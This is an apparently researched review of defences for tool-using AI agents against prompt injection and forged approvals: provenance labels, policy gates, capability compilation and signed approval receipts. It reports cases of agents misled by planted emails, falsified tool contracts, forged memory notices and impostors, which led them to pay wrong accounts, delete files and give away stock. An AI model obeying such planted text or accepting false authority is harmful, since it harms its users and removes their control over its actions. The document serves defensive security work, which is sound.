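In banking, the gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account. Without the gate, repeating the user's request in the prompt still let 31.9% of attacks succeed. The banking policy allows payments only to people the user has named or who already appear in the account's history. However, in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to the planted command by paying somebody in the history, and the gate allowed it. When the agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B instead, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved 41,250 simulated dollars. The attacker received nothing and the benchmark counted no successful attack, but the user still lost the money.

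Other harmful calls passed because a rule allowed more than the policy it was meant to enforce. The travel policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had asked for that event. The gate checked only whether the user had asked for some change, so a user's request to send an email was enough to let an attacker's event through. Weak rules also let the Llama agent delete 37 of the user's emails on an attacker's orders.

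The banking rule also blocked one kind of legitimate payment. A user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, so the gate couldn't distinguish it from a number planted there by an attacker. The problem was far worse in Slack, where ordinary tasks often involve people and links that the agent finds in messages. A gate that tracks where each argument came from can separate more of these cases, but it still needs a rule for arguments that come from documents.

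The zeros in the table also warrant caution, because Yu and colleagues revised the banking policy after it blocked ordinary tasks and designed parts of the system with the other three settings in mind. Their company, Corners, hasn't released the software, so outsiders can check the published rules but can't run the gate.

### What the gate itself trusts

A gate moves the decision out of the model but still relies on its policy, its tool descriptions and the records it reads. An attacker who can change any of these doesn't have to deceive the model.

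Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even output drafted in advance. Yu and colleagues' system doesn't meet this requirement because a language model drafts its rules. Their results suggest the danger is manageable if code checks the drafts for defects and a person reads them, which is feasible when a policy produces only ten rules. Hand-written rules aren't automatically better, as the baggage gate showed. At the least, the agent must not be able to change the policy while it works.

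Some gates also trust what a tool's supplier declares about it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes a gate that hides dangerous tools from the model unless the task needs them and somebody has authorised their use. The gate decides this using each tool's contract, which declares what the tool requires, what it does, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. Even a model that obeys every planted command can't call a hidden tool.

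Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, attacked this gate by falsifying the contracts. Suppose the task is to summarise an email. If an attacker edits the email-sending tool's contract to list the tool as completing the task in a single step, the gate offers the tool to the model. This attack exposed the dangerous tool every time. Changing only the risk label of a tool that the task didn't need never worked, because the gate offers only tools that appear to be needed.

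The ContractGuard defence checks contracts before the gate reads them. It rejects contracts without a trusted signature and compares the important fields with a trusted copy. When a tool runs, ContractGuard also discards any effect not declared in the contract, because a tool with a valid contract can still do something else.

The full set of checks reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero. Iyer and Suresh Babu tried every combination of changes in their model, 256 for each tool that was open to attack. That search exposed a flaw in an earlier version of ContractGuard, which let an attacker keep a trusted signature while deleting the authorisation requirement. They also tested six commercial and open models, including Claude Opus 4.8. All six called the exposed tool without ContractGuard, and none did with it. The tests used a simplified world of 100 tools, and the result holds only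 if an attacker cannot alter the trusted copy.

Records are the hardest of the three to protect, because they have to change in ordinary use. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, the gate blocked every attack while its record of authorisations was genuine. When the researchers let planted text add a false authorisation to that record, 25% of attacks succeeded.

A payment history has a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could send a small payment to the user's account and so appear in its history as a known party. A rule that allows payments to anyone in the history would then allow payments to the attacker. AgentDojo's attackers can't create transactions, so its results don't cover this attack. A company could treat only accounts it has paid before as known, or require confirmation for recent additions.

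The accounts agent also shouldn't have a tool that edits the supplier register. If it did, a misled agent could replace the supplier's account number with the thief's and then request the transfer. The gate's own lookup would return the thief's number, which would match the one in the request.

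## Tracking where each argument came from

Suppose the clerk asks the accounts agent to pay 800 euros to a caterer the company has never used. She tells it to take the account number from the caterer's bill, which she has saved as a file. The thief has sent an email claiming the caterer has changed banks. The agent reads the bill and the email, then calls the transfer tool with the thief's number. The amount is correct, the clerk did ask for a payment, and the agent needs no approval below 1,000 euros. The supplier register has no entry for the caterer, so a tool gate can't look up the right account.

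*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking, because the attacker changes one argument in a call to a tool the user wants the agent to use. In the paper's tests, limiting the agent to suitable tools worked much better against attacks that needed a different tool than against within-tool hijacking. Refusing every account number that appears only in a document would stop the thief, but it would also stop the honest caterer from getting paid. The gate needs a record showing that the number came from the email and not from the bill. A record of where a value came from and what it passed through is called its provenance.

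### Following a value to the call

Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a tool gate that gives data one of five trust labels. From lowest to highest, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, the user's messages and the developer's instructions. For the caterer's bill, tracking could work like this:

1. The runtime labels each value when it arrives. The 800 euros comes from the clerk's message. The company has chosen to treat files saved by its staff as trusted tool output and outside emails as untrusted.
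2. The label stays with the value through every operation. If a formatting tool copies the thief's number from the email into a payment form, the number on the form is still untrusted, even though the company's own tool produced the form.
3. A value made from several others gets the lowest of their labels.
4. Before the transfer runs, the gate checks the labels of its arguments. ARM's default is to refuse the call if any of them is below trusted tool output.

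If $A(v)$ is all the data that $v$ depends on, directly or through earlier steps, and $\tau(u)$ is the label of one piece of that data, the trust level of $v$ is

$$\mathrm{MinTrust}(v) = \min_{u \in A(v)} \tau(u)$$

Suppose the clerk also asks the agent to add the delivery charge, and the only mention of it is 50 euros in an email. The possible arguments then get these labels:

| Argument | Depends on | Label | Result |
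|---|---|---|---|
| Account number in the bill | The saved file | Trusted tool output | Accept |
| Account number in the thief's email | The email | Untrusted tool output | Refuse |
| 800 euros | The clerk's message | User's message | Accept |
| 850 euros | The clerk's message and an email | Untrusted tool output | Refuse |

A label shows where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The delivery charge may be legitimate, and a false number in a trusted file would pass the check. Unlike a text filter, though, the check doesn't depend on how the text is written. If the thief's email imitates a register entry, the model may treat it as genuine, but the runtime records which tool returned the text and labels the number as coming from an email.

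ARM can also label fields separately. In one of Chinaei's examples, a contact record contains a trusted name and an email address that an outsider supplied. The agent may use the name but can't send a message to the address. If the whole record had one label, the company would have to either trust the address or stop the agent from using the name.

### Getting the label past the model

Step 2 is easy in ordinary code, because the runtime can track what goes into each operation. But a language model reads its whole context before it writes an account number, and the runtime can't determine which passage the model used. ARM's published algorithm takes the list of data behind each call as given, so it doesn't solve this problem.

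*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2025) introduced CaMeL, which keeps the planning model away from outside text. According to *ToolFence* (Li and colleagues), this model writes a program from the trusted request. A separate, quarantined model processes the untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.

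To pay the caterer, the program would open the bill, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and transfer 800 euros to that account. It would never open the thief's email. If the task required the email, the extracted number would carry a tag showing its source, and a policy could block the transfer.

This design is slow. *ToolFence* timed 200 AgentDojo runs with the model Qwen3-max. An undefended agent took 6.31 seconds on average, while CaMeL took 81.7 seconds, 12.95 times as long, because it repeatedly calls models to write code. CaMeL stopped every attack in the paper's main AgentDojo test but completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3% for the undefended agent.

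*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo and got a very different security result. For the most successful group of attacks, the success rate was 0.32% with Qwen-3.8-27B, 28.14% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 36.09% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The *ToolFence* figure is an average over several kinds of attack, but that can't explain the gap, because the average would be above zero if any kind often succeeded. The two teams used different models and their own test setups, and both were presenting a competitor to CaMeL. It would be unwise to rely on either figure until someone explains the difference. In Choi and colleagues' tests, CaMeL's normal mode let through 23.1% of false-data attacks.

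Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, let one model read everything and assume the worst about what it used. Their system, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and tool results in a graph. It treats each message the model writes as dependent on every message in the history the model received. The company writes its policy in Datalog, a language for logical rules. A strict policy for payments might be:

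```
Tainted(e) :- OutsideText(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(p)    :- Payment(p), Tainted(p).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". An event is tainted if it is outside text or depends on a tainted event, and FORGE blocks any tainted payment. Under this policy, the agent can't pay anyone once it has read an outside email, because every later message depends on that email.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a policy of this strict kind on AgentDojo, along with a looser one. The looser policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so the agent can still act after reading outside text. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and every version in the table also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

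| Version | Attack success | Benign utility | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime defence | 14.1% | 83.7% | 5.93 s |
| FORGE, strict policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE, looser policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 7.70 s |

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the harmful call. If attacks that FORGE fully blocked are not counted as successes, the looser policy's attack success rate was 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final reply, which FORGE didn't check. A much simpler defence, in which a model picks the allowed tools based on the user's request, let 3.1% of attacks succeed and kept benign utility at 73.4%. Whether FORGE's extra protection is worth the lost tasks depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

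The looser policy raised the median running time by about 6% but the mean by 30%, so a minority of runs probably became much slower. In a customer-service test with 32 agents running at once, the median policy check took only 0.19 milliseconds on the server, so most of the delay probably comes from the model trying again after a refusal.

FORGE's graph can include approvals too. In one test, several agents worked together to assess drug side effects, and each needed a supervisor's approval before it could query the US drug-label database. The policy required the approval to be in the history of that instance of the agent, so an approval from an earlier session didn't count. FORGE reduced the number of unauthorised queries from 40 in 15 trials to zero, and the agents still reached the correct answer in every trial. The mean time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because refused agents had to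 ask for approval and try again.

### Permissions compiled from the user's request

ToolFence doesn't try to follow everything the model has read. It decides in advance where each sensitive argument must come from, then compares the value in the call with that source. Before the agent starts, an isolated model reads the user's request and the company's reviewed list of tools, but no outside text. It produces a set of capabilities, which are permissions for particular kinds of call. For the caterer's bill, a capability would contain:

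- **Tool:** bank transfer.
- **Amount:** exactly 800 euros, as stated in the request.
- **Account:** a value from the account field of the bill, as the file tool returned it in this session.
- **Uses:** one.

Ordinary code checks every call against these capabilities. It refuses the thief's number because the number isn't in the bill's account field. It also refuses a second payment to the caterer because the first used up the capability. Tool results can supply a value that a capability requires but can't create a capability.

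On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced attack success from 21.2% to zero, while benign utility fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On the subset used to time CaMeL, ToolFence took 10.3 seconds, 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent. In a separate test on ASB, a benchmark that includes attacks on an agent's memory, removing ToolFence's argument checks raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%.

But checking where the arguments came from is not enough, because a duplicate payment can take every argument from a legitimate source. Li and colleagues gave ToolFence 285 unauthorised calls and added its checks one at a time. Matching the tool stopped 31 calls, and checking the source of the arguments stopped another 23. Checking that the call came at the right stage of the work stopped 113 more, and the limit on uses stopped another 113. The proportions are a poor guide to real attacks, because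 the researchers had added calls that came at the wrong stage or repeated a completed action.

ToolFence allowed the last five calls. All came from one task in which the user's own request included the attacker's account number, described as a new landlord's. ToolFence accepted the number because the user had supplied it. The same would happen if the thief persuaded the clerk to type his number into her request. ToolFence refused none of the 227 legitimate calls in the test.

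PACE also compiles permissions from the authenticated request, but with ordinary code. It then makes two checks on each call. A path check asks whether secret data or outside text could have flowed into a harmful action. An effect check asks whether the user's request authorises everything the call would do, including the operation, its target and the amount it may spend. The *PACE* researchers ran the same 1,167 cases with different parts of the system switched on. The AgentDojo cases gave these results:

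| Version | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Effect check only | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Full PACE | 0.0% | 67.2% |

The path check stopped the attacks because it blocked nearly every call. Outside text could have influenced most calls in real work, so that possibility alone is a poor reason to refuse one. On a benchmark for personal assistants, 31.0% of attacks succeeded against the path check alone, and none succeeded against the effect check alone. The effect check therefore seems to provide most of the protection, and several partial versions of PACE were as secure as the full system.

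Li and colleagues also attacked PACE with a program that revised its planted text after each failure, up to 50 times per case. It reached the attacker's goal in 21 of 30 cases against an undefended agent and in none against PACE. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate against PACE runs from zero to 11.4%. Every goal lay outside what the user had authorised, so the test didn't cover attacks that stay within that authorisation.

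The version of PACE in these tests can restore a call that the path check blocked if the effect check accepts it, so PACE's mathematical guarantees about data paths don't fully apply to this version. PACE decides without calling a model, which avoids the main source of delay in CaMeL.

### What a refused call gives away

Refusing a call can itself give the agent information. Suppose an attacker plants an email telling the agent to open an employee's salary record and then write to an outside address. The gate refuses to open the record, but the refusal may reveal that the record exists and is confidential, and the agent can put that in its message. The refused call returned no data, so there is no label to follow. Chinaei calls this kind of leak causality laundering.

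ARM handles this by recording the refused call and linking it to the next call, which it also refuses. Chinaei tested ARM in three hand-built scenarios involving a leak through a refusal, an email whose contents passed through a formatting tool, and a contact record with an untrusted address. ARM stopped all three, and each check took less than a millisecond. A simpler gate, which only checked that a value had appeared somewhere in the agent's history, stopped none. Chinaei designed each scenario to show something the simpler gate couldn't do and used no live model, so the tests don't show how often ARM would obstruct ordinary work.

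It could do so often, because an honest agent whose call is refused will usually try something else, as the agents in FORGE's drug-safety test did when they went back for approval. ARM would refuse that next call. Under the published algorithm, this refusal would count against the following call too, so a single mistake seems enough to halt the session. A company could limit the rule to calls that send information outside. Chinaei also acknowledges that ARM can miss a leak if the agent waits before passing the information on.

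### Where tracking fails

A value can lose its label when a model rewrites it. PACE recognises exact copies and some standard encodings, but not paraphrases, translations or text that the model has split into pieces. Account numbers are fairly safe because the model has to copy every digit. Amounts are less safe, since "eight hundred" in an email may become 800 in the transfer. If the label is lost and the rule requires a match with an approved source, the gate refuses a legitimate payment. If the rule instead looks for secret or outside data, it finds none and lets the call through.

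An attacker can also influence which value the agent chooses without supplying that value. Suppose the caterer's bill lists two accounts, one of them closed, and a planted email tells the agent to use the closed one. The number comes from the bill, so ToolFence's source check would accept it. FORGE's strict policy would refuse the payment because the agent had read the email, but it would refuse a payment to the correct account for the same reason.

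Some tasks require an agent to act on outside content. Li and colleagues give the example of logging in to a website that emails the user a one-time code and says where to enter it, so the agent has to follow the site's instructions. AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, requires agents to change their plans as they learn more. In the *PACE* tests, CaMeL completed between zero and 3.75% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, depending on the model, while undefended agents completed 63 to 75%. CaMeL probably did so badly because it plans before it reads outside content. PACE stayed within three percentage points of the undefended agents on the full benchmark, but in the smaller set used to test its parts, utility fell from 66.7% to 33.3%.

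One remedy is to raise a value's label after a proper check. If an employee phones the caterer on a known number and confirms the new account, the agent should be able to use it. Chinaei considers this an open problem, because an attacker would try to misuse whatever raises the label. He suggests a logged permission that applies only to a specific value or operation and that the model cannot control.

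Labels and policies also take work to write. Someone has to decide how far to trust each source and assign ARM's separate labels for fields. FORGE needs a complete policy before the agent starts and doesn't adapt it to an unexpected request. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that it may omit or distort a rule. They check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the original text. Datalog also lets software search for contradictory or redundant rules before anyone uses them. ToolFence and PACE don't need a policy for every task, but someone still has to specify what each tool does and which of its arguments are sensitive.

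### Letting a model grant exceptions

ToolFence's initial set of capabilities may leave out a step that the task needs. When the agent proposes such a step, a second isolated model (GPT-4.1-mini in the tests) decides whether to add a capability for it. With this judge, agents under attack completed 44.3% of their tasks on ASB. Without it, the set of capabilities stayed fixed and agents completed 35.8%, fewer than the 40.1% they completed with no defence.

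The judge gives false text another way in, though a narrow one. It sees the exact arguments of the proposed call, which come from a model that has read the thief's email, even though the judge itself hasn't. Suppose the email says that the company must add new caterers to its list of payees before paying them, and the agent proposes to add the thief's account. No capability covers that call, so it goes to the judge, where it looks like a plausible step towards paying a caterer. The judge can assess whether the step fits the request, but it has no independent evidence of whose account it is.

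On ASB, the judge hardly affected security. Attack success was 5.1% with it and 4.8% without it. When a model judged every call, attack success was 7.0% and the agent was 3.6 times slower than an undefended one. With ToolFence, it was 1.8 times slower. These figures support using a judge only for exceptions.

The results were much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their text over several records that the agent reads during a long task. ToolFence reduced attack success from 76.3% to 29.4% with Qwen3-max, and from 82.1% to 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers attribute some failures to the judge, because an attacker can make a harmful action look necessary for the task. They don't report how many attacks succeeded this way. ToolFence also stores the general form of an approved capability for later sessions. It checks the values again each time, but if the judge approves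 too broad a form, the mistake could affect those sessions too.

The other systems keep models out of these decisions. Chinaei argues that a defence which relies on the model under attack shares that model's weaknesses, and nothing a model writes can widen PACE's permissions. A compromise for the accounts agent would be to let the judge approve extra lookups, while requests for a new payee or a payment always go to a person with the authority to approve them.

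## Deciding who may approve, and rejecting everyone else

After a gate holds the 4,800-euro payment for approval, it must verify any approval it receives using evidence that a forger can't supply, such as the manager's login and the company's own list of who may approve what. The wording alone isn't enough, because a forged approval can match a genuine one word for word.

### How models respond to a claim of authority

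*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, first posted by the independent researcher Jun Wen Leong in August 2026, tested how models respond to forged notices. A file-management agent had a record in its memory with an order to preserve a directory. Leong added a second record, with an official-looking header and an order to delete the directory. With one fixed wording, and instructions that didn't forbid deletion, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the deletion tool in all 150 trials. Without the header, the rates were 0%, 36% and 62% respectively. Anthropic's models ignored these notices. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the deletion in 69.3% of trials when the deletion order was the third item in an ordinary task list.

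The rates depend heavily on how the notices are worded and how the calls are scored. Across 50 varied notices and 29 models, the average rate was 1.2% under the rule Leong had fixed in advance, which counted only calls that named the protected directory. It rose to 12.9% when Leong also counted calls that would have deleted a folder containing that directory.

In the test closest to a false approval, the instructions forbade deletion, the user asked for a deletion anyway, and only the record in memory varied. With a false record that the agent's permissions had temporarily increased, models attempted the deletion in 53 of 150 trials, and 50 of those attempts came from GPT-4.1-mini. Models never attempted it when the record contained an operational reason instead, or when there was no record.

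A model can resist one style of notice without checking authority. GPT-5.5 never obeyed a notice with emphatic "override" markers, but in 80.7% of trials it obeyed a polite one that described a cleanup as "pre-approved through normal operational channels". A plain request that claimed no authority worked in 84% of trials, so the model was probably reacting to the tone of the emphatic notice.

Telling the model to check the claim first isn't reliable either. Under one version of that instruction, GPT-4.1-mini questioned the notice in 141 of 150 trials and attempted the deletion in six. Under a longer version, which ended by telling it to continue with the user's request, it never questioned the notice and attempted the deletion every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned every forged notice, but also questioned a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials.

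In October, Leong told readers not to cite the first version of the paper for its headline results. That version used a keyword search to measure whether models recognised the forgery, and the search counted sentences such as "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim" as recognition. In a new run, two AI judges agreed that the model expressed doubt in only 25 of the 509 cases where it then attempted the deletion.

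### What an external monitor stopped

Leong also built a monitor, which is ordinary code outside the model. It admits a memory record only if the record has a valid signature, is less than five minutes old and hasn't been used before. It allows a deletion only if the runtime has already issued a permission token for the folder concerned. The model never sees these tokens.

Leong ran 1,350 trials with three models and a sandbox of real files. In 750 of them, the record was forged, altered, out of date, already used or unsigned, and the monitor rejected every one before calling the model. In the other 600, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the folder their token permitted, and none of the attempts succeeded. In 34 of those attempts, the model used a link inside the permitted folder that pointed outside it. A simple comparison of folder names would have allowed all 34. The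 trials show that the code worked as designed, but not how it would hold up against an attacker searching for bugs. Leong released no code for others to test.

The monitor did let through deletions that arrived by a genuine channel. In 42 trials, a program authorized to write to the agent's memory signed a record containing an attacker's request for a deletion. The runtime had already issued a token for the folder involved, and the deletion ran in 31 trials. Every check passed correctly, because the program had signed the record, nobody had altered it, and the token covered the folder, but no check tested whether anyone entitled to decide had wanted the deletion.

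In another 150 trials, the runtime issued no token. The models attempted 123 deletions in response to the same kind of signed record, and the monitor denied them all. The record's signature was valid in both sets of trials, so the token accounts for the different outcome.

The accounts agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the company's mail program signs every email it imports, including the thief's. The signature proves only that the email came through the mail program. If the agent has a standing grant to pay up to 1,000 euros, the thief may get 800 euros without further approval. The runtime should issue permission for the 4,800-euro payment only after an eligible person has approved it.

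### Agents that accepted the wrong person

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that could use email, a command line and Discord. Each agent's instructions identified its owner. An agent called Ash belonged to a researcher named Chris.

Another researcher, whose requests Ash had already refused, changed their Discord display name to "Chris". In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's fixed user ID didn't match and refused again. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no history there to compare against, and it accepted the name. It deleted its memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access on the impostor's orders. A researcher later used the same trick to make Ash email its whole contact list a defamatory message about an invented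 emergency.

Putting the owner's user ID in Ash's instructions would have helped on Discord. But several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found a method that worked, so an agent that has rejected several impostors may still accept the next one.

Other researchers got agents to comply without impersonating anyone. Two agents ran commands for a researcher who wasn't their owner, and Ash gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails. The agents mostly refused only requests that looked harmful, so an ordinary-looking request from a non-owner usually succeeded.

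Confirmation steps also failed. A researcher who didn't own Ash asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it offered to reset its whole email setup and asked for confirmation. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) observe in *Approve What, Exactly?* that both confirmations came from the person who had made the request. Ash carried out the reset and lost access to its mail, but the email with the secret remained on the provider's server.

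In another test, two agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. The agents were right not to believe it, but they confirmed their decision by asking the Discord account, which a real impostor would have controlled. They also refused a photograph the sender offered as proof. Refusing was sensible because the sender had chosen the proof, but a real owner who had lost his account would have had no way to regain control. A company needs a recovery procedure that doesn't depend on the agent or the disputed account.

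These are single cases from early software, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. The same study also records successes, including an agent that resisted more than 14 attempts to gain authority with fake administrator tags. Shapira and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the agents' instructions, which named an owner but gave the model no way to verify who was speaking.

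Forged text can also change the rules about who may approve. Joanna Stern's account for The Wall Street Journal, republished by To Vima, describes her newsroom's test of Claudius, an Anthropic agent that ran a vending machine. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive and was supposed to stop it from giving away stock. A reporter showed Claudius fake board minutes in which the board suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything became free. Anthropic told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than its public products. Better guardrails might have exposed the minutes as fake, but if the agents had relied on a list of approvers that they could read and not change, the minutes could not have removed Seymour's authority.

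### Seven checks, in order

Kodathala and colleagues propose that an approval can protect an action only if a compromised agent couldn't have produced the approval. That rules out any "yes" in a chat the agent can write to. A gate can use seven checks to apply this principle and then test the approver's authority. It should refuse the approval if any check fails or if it can't complete one.

1. Did the approver prove her identity with a login or key that neither the agent nor an outsider can use? This rejects the copied display name that Ash accepted.
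2. Did someone other than the agent enrol that login or key as hers? This rejects a valid signature from a key that the agent registered in her name.
3. Does her role cover this kind of action and this amount? This rejects a genuine approval from a warehouse manager who has no say over payments.
4. Does she have the authority to take this action herself? This rejects an approval from someone whose account lets her release any request in the queue, whatever it does.
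5. Is she a different person from the requester? This rejects both of the confirmations that Ash received.
6. Do the approvals together meet the required number and mix of roles? This rejects two signatures from one person with two accounts. It also rejects two from finance where the policy calls for one from finance and one from purchasing.
7. Does she still have this authority just before the action runs? This rejects an approval from someone who has since left the company.

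The checks on identity and enrolment have to come first, because the later checks look up a person's permissions, and even an accurate list of roles doesn't help if a thief can pose as the finance manager. Kodathala and colleagues include "enrollment squatting" among their twelve attacks on approvals. They also point out that neither a passkey stored on the agent's own machine nor a one-time-code secret that the agent can read gives independent protection. The company should therefore enrol approvers through a process the agent can't reach, and give the agent no tool that edits the list of approvers.

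### Approvers who couldn't take the action themselves

The fourth check comes from a design problem recorded in TYPO3's *ADR-133* (2026), which covers software that runs agents inside TYPO3, a system for managing websites. When an agent needs approval, its run pauses, and when the run resumes, it acts with the permissions of the person who started it. The developers had also created an approval right that let ordinary users release other people's paused runs. A user who wasn't an administrator could therefore release a tool reserved for administrators, and it would run with someone else's permissions. *ADR-133* describes such an approval step as "a queue, not a gate". The flaw is another example of Hardy's confused deputy, because the software never compared the permissions behind the call with those of the person who released it.

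Under the rule accepted on 9 August 2026, the software looks up the approver's current account and checks whether she could run every pending call that would change something. If there is any she couldn't run, the software returns the whole run to the queue, where someone with the right permissions can approve it. The software also doesn't let deleted accounts or service accounts, which belong to programs, approve changes. Much of the permission check applies only to people, so a service account might otherwise pass by default. Anyone with the approval right can still reject a run, since a rejection changes nothing.

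The rule currently matters only for tools that come from elsewhere, because none of the software's built-in tools declares that it changes anything. It also depends on each tool's declaration being true, which is the weakness that Iyer and Suresh Babu exploited in tool contracts. The rule doesn't cover reading, so an approver can release a lookup that she couldn't run herself, although TYPO3's developers note that she can't see the results of another user's run.

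An accounts department may not want to copy the rule literally. If it deliberately gives payment approvers no access to the bank, a test for bank access would reject every proper approver. The department should instead check whether the approver has authority over the outcome, which here means authority to commit 4,800 euros of this budget to this supplier.

### Signed approval records

The gate and, later, an auditor need a record of the approval that the agent couldn't have written. Kodathala and colleagues read the programming interfaces of ten agent runtimes and found none that produces an approval record an outsider can verify. Schrock (2026) proposes a format for one in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company behind the format. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF),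 not a standard. The August 2026 revision expires on 10 February 2027, and the IETF allows people to cite such drafts only as work in progress.

The software first writes the proposed action as a structured document and computes its digest, $h$. For each approver, it then builds a second document containing $h$ and the terms of the approval. The approver signs the digest of that document with a private key. Leaving out some fields, the signature of approver $i$ is

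$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{k_i}\big(H(h \,\|\, \text{policy version} \,\|\, \text{initiator} \,\|\, \text{approver}_i \,\|\, \text{round} \,\|\, \text{expiry})\big)$$

Here $k_i$ is the approver's private key and $H$ is the digest function. The company that runs the approval system could forge a shared-key receipt like Basu's, but it can't forge this signature because it doesn't have $k_i$.

Several of the fields support the eligibility checks. The signature covers the exact policy version, so an approval given under last year's limits can't satisfy this year's. The round is a random value that all approvers of the same attempt share. Without it, someone who needed two approvals could combine one signature from Monday's failed attempt with another from Tuesday's.

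Schrock also forbids the initiator of an action from approving it. Accountants call this separation of duties, which means no one person can both start a payment and authorise it. In the draft's example, however, the initiator is an agent. If the accounts department also recorded the agent as the initiator, the finance manager could ask it for a payment and then approve the payment herself, because the record would show two different identifiers. The gate has to compare the approver with the person whose login started the request.

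A valid signature proves only that someone used the key enrolled under the manager's identifier. The link between that key and the manager is only as reliable as the directory that lists it. An auditor who checks the record offline can't tell whether the company has since revoked her authority, or whether another system has already used the approval. The signature also doesn't prove that she understood the payment, that it was lawful or safe, or that it took place. In Schrock's words, "A receipt is evidence, not authorization." The company's software still has to check her role, limit and current status before it pays.

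### The invoice example

At the invoice company, one approval from the finance manager is enough, so the sixth check adds little. The table shows how the gate would treat seven approvals.

| Requester | Evidence of approval | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | An unsigned log entry with the manager's name | 4,800 euros | Refused at check 1: nobody proved their identity |
| Clerk | A signature from a key the agent enrolled as the manager's | 4,800 euros | Refused at check 2: the agent controlled the enrolment |
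| Clerk | Another purchasing clerk's signature | 4,800 euros | Refused at check 3: wrong role |
| Clerk | The manager's signature | 12,000 euros | Refused at check 3: above her 10,000-euro limit |
| Manager | The manager's signature | 4,800 euros | Refused at check 5: she made the request |
| Clerk | The manager's signature, but she changes jobs before the payment runs | 4,800 euros | Refused at check 7: she no longer has the authority |
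| Clerk | The manager's signature | 4,800 euros | Accepted, provided that she signed for this exact payment and nobody has used the approval before |

The manager's approval of her own request is the hardest of these to catch because the approval is genuine. She logged in with her own key, and her role authorizes her to spend the money. A gate that checked only her identity and spending limit would let the payment through.

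After refusing, the gate should send the request to another eligible person, whom the company has to appoint in advance. Otherwise no one could approve an urgent request from the manager, and she might be tempted to borrow a colleague's login, which would defeat the first check.

She could also ask the clerk to submit the request for her. The gate would then accept her approval because the requester and approver are different people with the right roles. A company can make this harder by requiring a second approver from another department for large payments, but no check on identity or role can reveal a private agreement between two employees.

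## Tying an approval to one action and using it once

Before accepting the finance manager's signature, the gate in the invoice example checked that she had signed for this exact payment and that the approval was unused. Without those checks, a genuine approval can do as much harm as a forged one. After she signs, the agent could replace the supplier's account number with the thief's. It could pay the invoice twice, or pay it weeks later, after someone has paid the bill by hand. It could also treat her approval as covering next month's invoice because the two invoices look alike.

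European payment law already deals with part of this problem. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) governs how payment companies authenticate their customers. For a remote electronic payment, the company must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and produce an authentication code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The company may accept each code only once. A customer can approve a batch of payments with one code, which covers the total amount and the named payees. The European Banking Authority notes that the regulation doesn't specify a technical method.

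An approval linked to the amount and payee would stop the agent from sending the 4,800 euros to the thief, but it wouldn't distinguish between two invoices for the same amount from the same supplier. Many of an agent's other actions, such as deleting a file, have no amount or payee. An approval therefore needs to cover every argument of the call.

### A gateway that runs only the approved call

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU, short for Agent Step-Up, as a reference design for their tests. It runs on a separate machine, and the agent can reach the bank only through it. For the invoice, it would work like this:

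1. The agent sends its transfer call. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, the descriptor, which lists the tool, every argument and its type, everything the call would affect, the requester and the session. It refuses a call with an undeclared argument or more than one amount.
2. The gateway computes a digest of the descriptor.
3. The gateway's policy requires approval for this payment, so it stores the descriptor under a new approval identifier. The agent receives the identifier and nothing else.
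4. The manager opens the gateway's approval page on her phone, which shows the payment from the stored descriptor. If she agrees, her passkey, a private key held on the phone, signs the digest together with the identifier and a nonce. (A nonce is a random value that the gateway uses only once.)
5. The gateway checks the signature against the key enrolled as hers and keeps it as a receipt.
6. The agent calls again with the identifier. If it also sends arguments and their digest differs from the stored one, the gateway refuses.
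7. The gateway changes the approval's status from "approved" to "consumed" in one indivisible step, then executes the stored call.

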